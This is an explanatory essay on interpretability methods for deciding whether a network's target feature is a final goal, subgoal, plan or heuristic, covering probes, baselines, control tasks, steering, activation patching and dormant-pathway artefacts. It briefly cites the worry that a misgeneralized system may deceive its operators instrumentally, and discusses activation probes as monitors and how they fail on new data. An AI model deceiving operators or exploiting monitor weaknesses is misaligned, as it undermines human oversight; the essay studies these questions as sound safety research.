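# Telling Final Goals from Plans, Subgoals and Heuristics in Interpretability Findings

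## Goals, subgoals, plans and heuristics, and the tools that look for them

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. A network turns an input into an output layer by layer, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers call a direction, channel or unit in these activations a feature if it varies with something a person can name, such as the position of an object in a game or the tone of a sentence. Occasionally they find a *target feature*, whose activity tracks something that the system moves towards or chooses. Occasionally they also manage *retargeting*, which means editing the feature so that the system pursues a different target. Whether such a feature is the network's goal depends on what "goal" means and on how strong the evidence from the edit is.

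Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which studies a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels (parallel grids of activations) that track where the cheese is, and they could change where the network went by changing a single activation. They described the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable. The experiment shows that information about the cheese influences the route, but it doesn't show whether the network pursues the cheese for its own sake, treats it as a step towards something else, or has only learned a reflex that the cheese triggers.

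### What a target can be

A *final goal*, which many writers call a terminal goal, is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake. A *subgoal*, or instrumental goal, is an outcome that it pursues because that outcome leads to another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a subgoal's value comes from what it achieves. The LessWrong page *terminal vs instrumental* offers a criterion that is easier to apply: a preference is terminal if it does not come from considering further consequences. By this criterion, a preference for eating chocolate is terminal for someone who enjoys it, while a preference for opening a car door usually isn't.

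The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a shopper who wants chocolate from the supermarket. The shopper has to drive there, so he or she pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and the shopper takes the keys back out. The shopper still wants chocolate but no longer wants the keys.

The essay then puts the distinction into a formula. Give each outcome *o* a utility U(o), a number for how good it is, and let P(o | a) be the probability that action *a* brings it about. The expected utility of the action is

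EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a),

summed over all outcomes, and the system picks the action with the highest total. In the worked example a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The two actions therefore score 0.9 and 0.3, and the system gives the drug. But penicillin has no entry in the utility function. All its appeal comes from the probabilities, so if one swaps them the system withholds the drug, although it wants exactly what it wanted before.

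The formula is too simple to include subgoals, as noted in the essay, because it maps actions directly to outcomes. Subgoals appear once a planner learns that some intermediate state reliably leads to its target outcome and starts aiming for that state directly to save computation. This shortcut works only as long as the intermediate state still reliably leads to the outcome.

However, nobody writes a utility function of this kind into an ordinary neural network, and training can produce things that are not goals. A *plan* is an internally represented sequence of future actions or states that guides what the system does next. The same plan can serve different final goals, and the places it passes through may show up as target features. A *heuristic* is a learned rule that links a situation to an action without representing the outcome. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned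 Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, helps distinguish heuristics from goals. It borrows from psychology the idea that a goal represents a future possibility, so behaviour that follows from a goal is proactive rather than reactive. It then defines a goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. A heuristic does not need such a function.

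Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. The *reward* is the score for a state or transition itself. The *expected value* of a state is the system's estimate of the total future reward from there. A state with no reward can still have a high expected value if it leads to reward later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses these terms to distinguish ends from means. Reward represents the ends, while expected value also reflects the steps toward them.

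The parallel can mislead, because the designers choose the reward and the trained network may pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for getting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

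### Three agents on one route

Suppose a small grid has a key, a locked door, and an exit behind the door. An agent picks up the key by walking onto it and opens the door by walking into it with the key. When the agent reaches the exit, a new grid starts with a new key. Three agents each walk from the start to the key, then to the door, and then to the exit.

One is an exit-seeker, with the exit as its final goal and the key as a subgoal. If reaching the exit brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0, picking up the key brings no reward, but the state of holding it has a high expected value.

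Another agent pursues keys for their own sake. Reaching the exit is its subgoal, because the next grid has another key.

The last follows a rule and has no goal of either sort. It walks to the nearest distinctive object, which in these grids happens to be the key, then the door once the key is gone, and then the exit once the door is open.

A researcher searches the three networks for a feature that tracks the key. Each could easily contain one. The exit-seeker and the key-collector both have to locate the key to fetch it. The rule-follower has to locate the nearest distinctive object, and since that object is the key at the start of every round, a feature for "nearest distinctive object" looks just like a feature for "key". The researcher then edits the feature to indicate the opposite corner, and each agent sets off for that corner. Retargeting has worked on all three agents, but the researcher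 has found a final goal only in the key-collector.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on a similar grid. The model read the grid as text and chose one move at a time. With the locked door in place, it fetched the key in all 100 runs, as all three agents above would have done.

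### Tools for looking inside

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods into two approaches. Reverse engineering means splitting a network into components and then working out what each one does. Concept-based interpretability means starting from a human concept, such as "position of the key", and looking for components that match it. People who look for goals inside networks use both approaches.

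A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. On plainer grids without a key, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, using the model's activations and the cell's coordinates. On 11 × 11 grids, a two-layer probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. The two-layer probe rarely missed the goal, though it tended to label neighbouring cells as the goal too. A result like this shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A baseline probe, which is the same probe trained on the raw input or on another model's encoding of it, may do just as well.

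*Activation patching*, also called resampling, tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as a grid with the key on the left and one with the key on the right, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the agent's moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this with grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's choice of moves shifted only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the words that describe the grid or at the position just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where their probes had read the grid had no effect, so a probe can read a fact at a position where patching a single layer doesn't change behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*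 that a successful patch shows a component to be sufficient for a change in behaviour, but not whether the behaviour needs that component, since other pathways may do the same job. The patch may also have activated a dormant pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector v to the activations h while the network runs, so the network continues with h + αv instead of h. The researcher varies the strength α to see how behaviour responds. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activations on one kind of input from the average on another. Mini and colleagues redirected their maze network both with simple vectors and with the single-activation edit.

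A *sparse autoencoder* is useful when the researcher has no particular concept in mind. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each list of activations with a handful of them. Its training penalises errors in rebuilding the original activations from the description, as well as descriptions that use many directions at once. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs on which a direction is active and names it as a feature, such as "key" or "politeness". The name may be misleading. Joshi and colleagues note that different dictionaries can meet the training objective about equally well, so any one of them may not match the network's own divisions. They also cite work in which automatically written descriptions scored well even on random structure.

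Some people doubt that goals can be found this way. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can realise the same goal. That conclusion seems stronger than the experiment supports. Sorting points into two groups is a weak example of a goal, and the classifier saw only weights, whereas the probes described above read activations on particular inputs. The result is better taken as a warning that the same goal may look quite different in two networks.

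### A ladder of evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to set out which claims each kind of result can support. The rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

Two things are associated when they tend to occur together. For example, a researcher might collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and find that the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

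In an intervention, the researcher replaces the activations at the layer and leaves the rest of the computation alone. A change in the refusal rate shows that intervening there affects refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

A counterfactual concerns a single case. For example, a model has complied with a harmful prompt, and a researcher asks what change in the activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds only for that run, and extending it to other inputs requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled supervision.

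Steering sits on the middle rung, where claims about goals most easily go beyond the evidence. If a vector reliably makes a model refuse more, the experiment has identified what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, a place to intervene that changes the behaviour. People tend to say that the model "has a refusal variable", but that the model itself computes with such a variable is a further claim. The vector may mix several concepts, it may be one of many that would work, or it may exploit a shortcut that the model never normally uses. Better evidence would be that the vector keeps its effect on new kinds of input, that the effect is specific, and that interventions on it combine as expected with the model's other computations.

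In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how readers interpret ordinary verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". The researchers attribute the mismatch to a young field's vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Readers can take the phrase "the model's goal" too strongly in the same way.

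### Means or end

The three agents in the grid give the same results at every rung of this ladder. A probe reads the key's position in each of them, and editing the feature redirects each of them. Even if someone could settle the counterfactual for one particular round, and show that the agent would have gone to the other corner if the feature had pointed there, that would be true of the exit-seeker, the key-collector and the rule-follower alike. One can therefore know that a variable is real, that the network computes with it and that it drives behaviour, and still not know whether it represents a means or an end.

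It would help to run a different experiment that removes the door from the grid, leaves the feature alone, and tests whether the agent still goes for the key. This is also an intervention, so it fits on the ladder, but nothing in the ladder leads a researcher to try it.

The distinction matters first for prediction. If the door is removed, the exit-seeker no longer needs the key and walks straight out, but the key-collector still fetches it. The rule-follower fetches the key if nothing else distinctive is closer, and would go to a flowerpot just as readily. An agent pursuing a subgoal also has reason to protect whatever else its final goal requires. *Instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of thing than terminal goals* gives the example of a baker who goes out for cocoa to bake a cake. The baker takes care not to smash the eggs, because the cake needs them. If cocoa were the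 final goal, the eggs would not matter. The post also proposes that a mind made up only of subgoals would be easier to correct, but this is still a research idea.

If the designers want the agent to leave the key alone, the right correction also depends on why it takes the key. An exit-seeker only needs another way out. Training it not to touch keys would leave its reason for getting through the door intact, and a capable agent may find some other method. Providing another way out would not stop a key-collector, and a rule-follower needs training on grids where the nearest object is the wrong one. The stakes are higher outside a grid. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system that competently pursues a wrong goal may deceive its operators for instrumental reasons. If so, a feature for deception could be real and steerable, but suppressing it would not remove the goal behind the deception.

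Mistaking a means for an end can also do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues study an assistant that learns a person's goals from their choices, and may conclude that someone likes vegetables when they eat them for their health. In their mathematical example, an agent must pass through a slightly penalized state to reach a very good one, which it can visit only rarely. If the learned reward gives even modest credit to the penalized state, the agent stays there permanently and gets the worst average score possible under the true reward. A researcher who misreads a target feature and then builds on that reading makes the same mistake about a machine that the assistant makes about a person.

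Real agents are less tidy than the three in the grid, partly because a trained network can keep using a shortcut after it has stopped being useful. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents whose training had included stretches without monsters picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moved at random. The first agent's behaviour is consistent with shields having become a final goal, but the agent could also have still been acting on an expected value that was accurate during training and no longer was.

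The language model in the grid also gave a mixed result. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs instead of 100%, so its tendency to pick up the key depended mostly on the door. Yet 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. And when two equally short paths led to the exit, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the key was mostly a subgoal, but something closer to a heuristic also led the model towards it.

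## Checking that a probe reads more than the input

A probe can decode a goal from a network that does not represent one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict whether an agent in the grid with the key and the locked door will go to the key or to the door next. All three agents go to the key until they have it, so the next target depends only on whether the key is still on the grid. The grid is the network's input, and almost any network that processes it will keep that information in its activations. The probe will score close to 100%, even on the rule-follower, which has no goals.

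The probe may also compute the label itself rather than read it from the activations. Suppose the label is the first step of the shortest route to the exit. The agent may represent only the positions of the walls, yet a large enough probe can learn to compute the route from them. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

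Information theory sets a limit here. If a network computes its activations h from an input x and nothing else, then for any label y

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The activations can't contain more information about the goal than the input does, unless the network also has something like a memory of earlier inputs. But a network can make information easier to read, and that is what the checks on a probe try to measure.

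### Comparing the probe with the input

The simplest check is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of a baseline probe trained on the raw input, using the same labels and train-test split.

For language models, the input is text, and the baseline is often a classifier that uses only word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. This baseline sometimes does nearly as well as the probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes that detect sycophantic answers with a word-count classifier by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The word-count classifier came within 0.01–0.03 of the probes on Google's Gemma model and within 0.03–0.08 on Meta's Llama. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a much larger gap for probes that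 detect harmful prompts, which reached 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text classifier reached 0.728.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 500 stories each and trained probes on the models' activations to predict the types of upcoming events, such as a change in a relationship between characters. For at least four events ahead, the probes did better than a constant guess based on how common each type is. The researchers then trained the same probes on another model's encoding of the story so far, which is also a common baseline for preference features. The probes on activations did significantly better than this baseline only for the very next event. Much of the apparent lookahead was therefore information already available in the preceding text.

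A baseline also needs access to everything the network has received. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes for a model's decision whether to intervene with a text classifier that read only the prompt. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model had reasoned, but substantially better afterwards. The researchers infer that the decision forms during reasoning. But after reasoning, the model could also draw on its own written reasoning, which the classifier had not read. A classifier that read both the prompt and the reasoning would be a harder test.

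If the baseline does as well as the probe, the result does not show whether the network represents the goal. Even if the network does represent it, the baseline could match the probe whenever the input makes the goal obvious.

### Random labels and weaker probes

A baseline on the input does not show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the labels are random but consistent. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

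A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was marginally more accurate on the real tags, but it could have memorised almost any labelling of the words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe guess the tag.

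Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a guard against probes that succeed because of their own capacity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of them failed almost completely on new inputs because they had memorised the training examples. Anyone who looked only at the training scores would have concluded that the model encoded the answer.

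One remedy is to weaken the probe. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy barely changed. Stronger weight decay and smaller training sets also helped in some cases, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs to memorise a lot then scores worse, without anyone choosing its size.

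A weak probe can miss information, though. On a harder task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on, the more complex probes stayed more accurate even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity. Some of the grammar may not be stored linearly. Similarly, a two-layer probe read the map in the grid-world language model far better than a linear one did. The model may store the map non-linearly, or the probe may be computing part of it.

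Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random label removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the task fairly trivial. The control score also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the probe had relied partly on the trained model's activations to memorise the labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity on two grammatical tasks because the word's identity, which fixes the random label, was easier to read than the grammar. Low selectivity can therefore occur because the input is very easy to read from the network's activations, even when the probe is not too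 strong.

A control works better when it is designed around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's reasoning would make a patch succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers they studied beat this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

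The same idea would work for goals. If an agent's inventory mostly determines what it fetches next, one can shuffle the "next item" labels among steps with the same inventory. A probe that clearly beats this control is reading something besides the inventory.

### Separating the goal from the input

A better test uses cases in which the input is the same but the goal differs. For example, an agent could be told to fetch either a key or a flowerpot, then walk through a grid that contains both, where it can no longer see the instruction. A baseline probe on the current grid can't predict the goal better than chance. If a probe on the activations can, the network must have retained information from earlier.

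*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes close to this design. The researchers trained a transformer on recorded behaviour in a grid world without labelling the subgoals that had produced it, but linear probes could still read those subgoals from the deeper layers. However, the subgoals were those of the agent in the recordings, and representing an agent's goals can help a network predict what the agent will do next. A goal that is present in the activations but not labelled in the input may therefore belong to the agent being predicted rather than to the network.

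Where such matched cases are hard to build, testing on a new dataset can at least show whether the probe learned a quirk of the old one. The harmfulness probes did well on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words occur in both harmless and harmful requests. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote using a different method, their AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. The text classifier's AUC also fell, to 0.640, but from a lower starting score.

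Researchers can also trace which features a probe relies on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that two features in a model's first layer carried most of the explained signal for a toxicity probe. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it seems to detect the prompt's subject area rather than its sentiment. A probe labelled "wants the key" could likewise rely on a feature that detects a nearby key.

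### Probes for subgoals in Craftax

*Searching for Goals*, a preliminary study of an agent that plays Craftax, shows how a baseline can undermine a promising result. Craftax is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which a player survives, fights monsters, gathers resources and makes tools. The agent gets a reward the first time it completes each achievement. Many achievements depend on others (a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood), and the author hoped this would encourage the agent to reason about subgoals.

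The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps. It received a symbolic description of the game and could use a buffer of past observations. The author reasoned that if the agent kept track of its current goal, that goal might appear in its activations, and changing it there might change the agent's behaviour.

The forum version, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, lists the four candidates the author trained linear probes for: the next achievement the agent will complete, the next type of item it will gather, the next item it will craft, and the next square it will interact with. The probes were very accurate, but so were linear probes on the raw observation. The observation and the inventory often show what to do next. An agent at a crafting table with enough wood and no pickaxe will probably make a pickaxe, whether it has a goal or only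 a habit.

Next, the author tried to make the agent pursue something else by steering it with the vectors the probes had learned, but this did not work. The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, because its activations contain no more information about goals than the observation does.

That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. If the observation already reveals the answer, a probe on the activations can do little better, so an agent with explicit goals could produce the same tie. It would help to check whether the activations predict the choice in cases where the observation leaves it open, such as when wood and stone are equally close and equally useful. The failed steering adds some support, but it tested only one way of editing the activations, and the author limits the claim about control to that technique.

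The test is also limited to the goals on its list of candidates. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that probing assumes someone can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to probe for. This test would have missed an agent that tracked something else, such as how safe its surroundings are.

### Moving goals through the weights

In the second half of the Craftax study, the author looked for goals in the network's weights instead. The author fine-tuned copies of the trained agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward. The twelve rewards included one only for killing cows, one only for making torches, and others for gathering coal or placing stone on water. During this training, the author heavily penalised changes to the weights to keep the changes small.

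The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new reward. So editing the weights changed what the agent pursued, which editing the activations had failed to do.

Three results suggest that these weights are related to particular tasks. When the author repeated the fine-tuning with five different random seeds, many of the same weights changed each time, whereas randomly selected weights would have almost no overlap. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. When the author copied in the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

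The author considers two explanations. The weights may evaluate how attractive each action is for a goal, so that copying them in makes one goal count for more. Or they may hold immediate associations, so that fine-tuning on coal strengthens heuristics for gathering coal. The author leans towards the second explanation and describes the agent as having goal-conditioned reflexes that can be at least partially retargeted, but no long-range reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal. The agent also seems to have separate weights for separate tasks, rather than one place where a researcher could write in an arbitrary target. The author calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal-relevant information that can be edited.

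This caution is justified, because the score on the new reward cannot distinguish between the explanations. An agent that attacks any cow in view will kill many cows, and so will an agent that represents a dead cow as an outcome and works towards it. The small number of weights also doesn't show that the original agent stored a goal there, because fine-tuning had just changed those weights to produce new behaviour. The experiment mainly shows that changing a small number of weights is enough to make the agent behave differently.

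### Information that does not govern the action

If a simple probe beats a strong baseline, fails on random labels, and still works when the input no longer predicts the goal, then the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read. The network may still not use that information, or may use it for something other than pursuing a goal.

Jung and colleagues' probes of story-writing models were most accurate on Gemma, but steering Gemma with a probe direction for changes in relationships did not give comparable control to steering OLMo. The probes were less accurate on OLMo, yet steering it at high strengths raised or lowered the share of relationship changes as intended.

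Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the gap more closely using the *realization effect*, a finding from behavioural economics. People who have lost money on paper tend to take more risks to win it back, but they take fewer once the loss is settled. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or closed. They used 756 pairs to compute a steering direction from "open" to "closed" at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B.

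The direction worked well as a readout. The "closed" prompt scored higher along it in 91.1% of 756 further pairs, and in 26 of 28 pairs that a different language model had written. For prompts that asked for a bet, the figure was 80.6%.

The researchers then tested whether the score was related to how much the model bet. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher went with bets about 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale of 1 to 1,000, but this difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer significant once they controlled for the subject, the amount and other properties of the prompts. Within pairs, the correlation between the change in score and the change in bet was only 0.072.

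Steering also had little effect. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at four positive strengths and one negative strength, each on the same 648 prompts. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at the positive strengths, but it also rose by about 12 francs at the negative one, and the median change was always zero. They think it most likely that the model represents whether an account is open but does not use this to choose a number.

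The experiment cannot quite establish that, because it lacks a convincing case in which the same steering works. When the researchers asked the model to label each scenario as open or closed, steering raised the share of "closed" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and even this result is uncertain because a mistake duplicated some instructions. An edit that barely changes the model's answer to a direct question may be too weak to reveal much about its bets. The researchers also edited only the last token, at only one layer.

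In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the key-and-door grid with GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded 3,194 decisions on a 9 × 9 grid and trained probes for the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. To make memorising harder, they tested the probes only on states that had not occurred in training. Before the model reasoned, the key and door probes were 100% accurate, but the prompt states whether the agent has the key and the grid shows the door, which makes this result less impressive. The position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance, and was at most one step off 95.5% of the time.

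The researchers wanted to know whether the model acts on what the probes read. They let q(s) be the probability that the probes give to state s, and fitted a score g(s) to the model's own moves, so that states it tends to move into score highly. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in s, the *belief-action gap* for the chosen action a is

R = maxₐ′ Σ q(s) g(T(s, a′)) − Σ q(s) g(T(s, a)).

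The gap is zero if no other move looks better by the decoded beliefs and the fitted scores. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Wrong beliefs do not explain the gap, since it was still 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times. But some of it may come from errors in the fitted scores, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from.

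A related experiment in a grid with four rooms found a starker contrast. From the same activations, the probe could predict the agent's actual move 45.4% of the time, but the best move 96.0% of the time. The best move follows from the agent's position and the map, so the probe may have worked it out from the position, which is the problem that control tasks address. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the best move and fails to make it. Three cases are harder to explain this way. In each, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately.

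Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves directly. When they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice in at least 90% of cases, or 62.5% when it was already very confident. Editing the activations changed the move much less often. They chose a stretch of the reasoning from which a probe could predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Completely replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

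The model may still use what the probe reads, despite these numbers. The probe predicted how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it made, and these may be separate variables. The researchers conclude only that the edits they tested do not reliably control the action, and they had no steering direction known to work in this model for comparison.

### Probes as monitors

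This may matter little to someone who wants a warning rather than an explanation. A monitor can be useful even if the network never uses the information, provided that the information continues to predict the behaviour of interest. In the Craftax agent, a probe for the next item would have given good forecasts, but a probe on the observation would have done just as well.

Okcu and colleagues asked the model simple questions about the grid while it was reasoning and used the answers to predict whether it would soon abandon a good move. A predictor based on the model's progress and current preferences had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.273, compared with 0.066 for random guessing. Adding the answers raised this to 0.334, even though corrections in the answers rarely coincided with changes of move. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a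 probe clearly outperformed a classifier based on word statistics, and that combining a probe with another detector often beat either one alone.

But a monitor needs the correlation to hold on the inputs it will receive. When the researchers set the harmfulness probes' threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

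## Checking that an intervention uses the network's own mechanism

Attempts to steer the Craftax agent, the betting model and the grid-world model mostly failed, which left open whether those networks used the information the probes had decoded. A successful edit doesn't settle the question either, because it can produce exactly the predicted behaviour by a route the network never uses on ordinary inputs. If patching a "key" direction sends an agent to the opposite corner, the agent may normally use that direction to find the key, or the patch may have activated a dormant pathway that produces the same moves.

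### A patch that works through a dormant unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole layer. Let v be a direction of length 1, h the activations in the current run and h′ the activations in another run. The patched activations are

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

The product v·h measures how far the activations extend along v. The patch replaces that amount with its value from the other run and doesn't change the part of the activations at right angles to v.

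Such a patch can change the output only if the two runs differ along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. But v can have both properties just by being the sum of two unrelated directions that have one each. The runs differ along the first, *disconnected* direction, but later layers don't respond to it. Changes along the second, *dormant* direction could affect the output, but the activation along it stays constant on ordinary inputs.

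The smallest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The unit h₁ is disconnected because its output weight is 0. h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, though setting it to any other value would add twice that value to the output. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

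Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), with x = 1 in the current run and x′ = 5 in the other.

1. The hidden units are h = (1, 0, 1) in the current run and h′ = (5, 0, 5) in the other.
2. The direction (1, 1, 0) has length √2, so v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).
3. This gives v·h = 1/√2 and v·h′ = 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
4. Multiplying v by 4/√2 gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched hidden units are (3, 2, 1).
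5. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

For any x and x′, the patched units are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, which is what the network outputs when its input is x′.

Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and also outputs 5, so the outputs do not distinguish the two patches. Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. The combined patch works because it reads the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes half of it into h₂, which an unedited network never does. The weight of 2 on h₂ makes up for the halving.

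### The same effect in GPT-2

To look for the effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The model should finish with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had traced how it does this. Some attention heads, the parts that move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. One component between them, the MLP in layer 8, seemed to contribute very little. (An MLP is a block that processes each position in the text separately.)

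The researchers searched for the position signal with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a direction such that patching along it produces a desired output. They ran it inside the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

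| Place of the patch | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, patching the learned direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole state, and the whole-state patch makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero also eliminates most of the direction's effect. The small network showed the same pattern.

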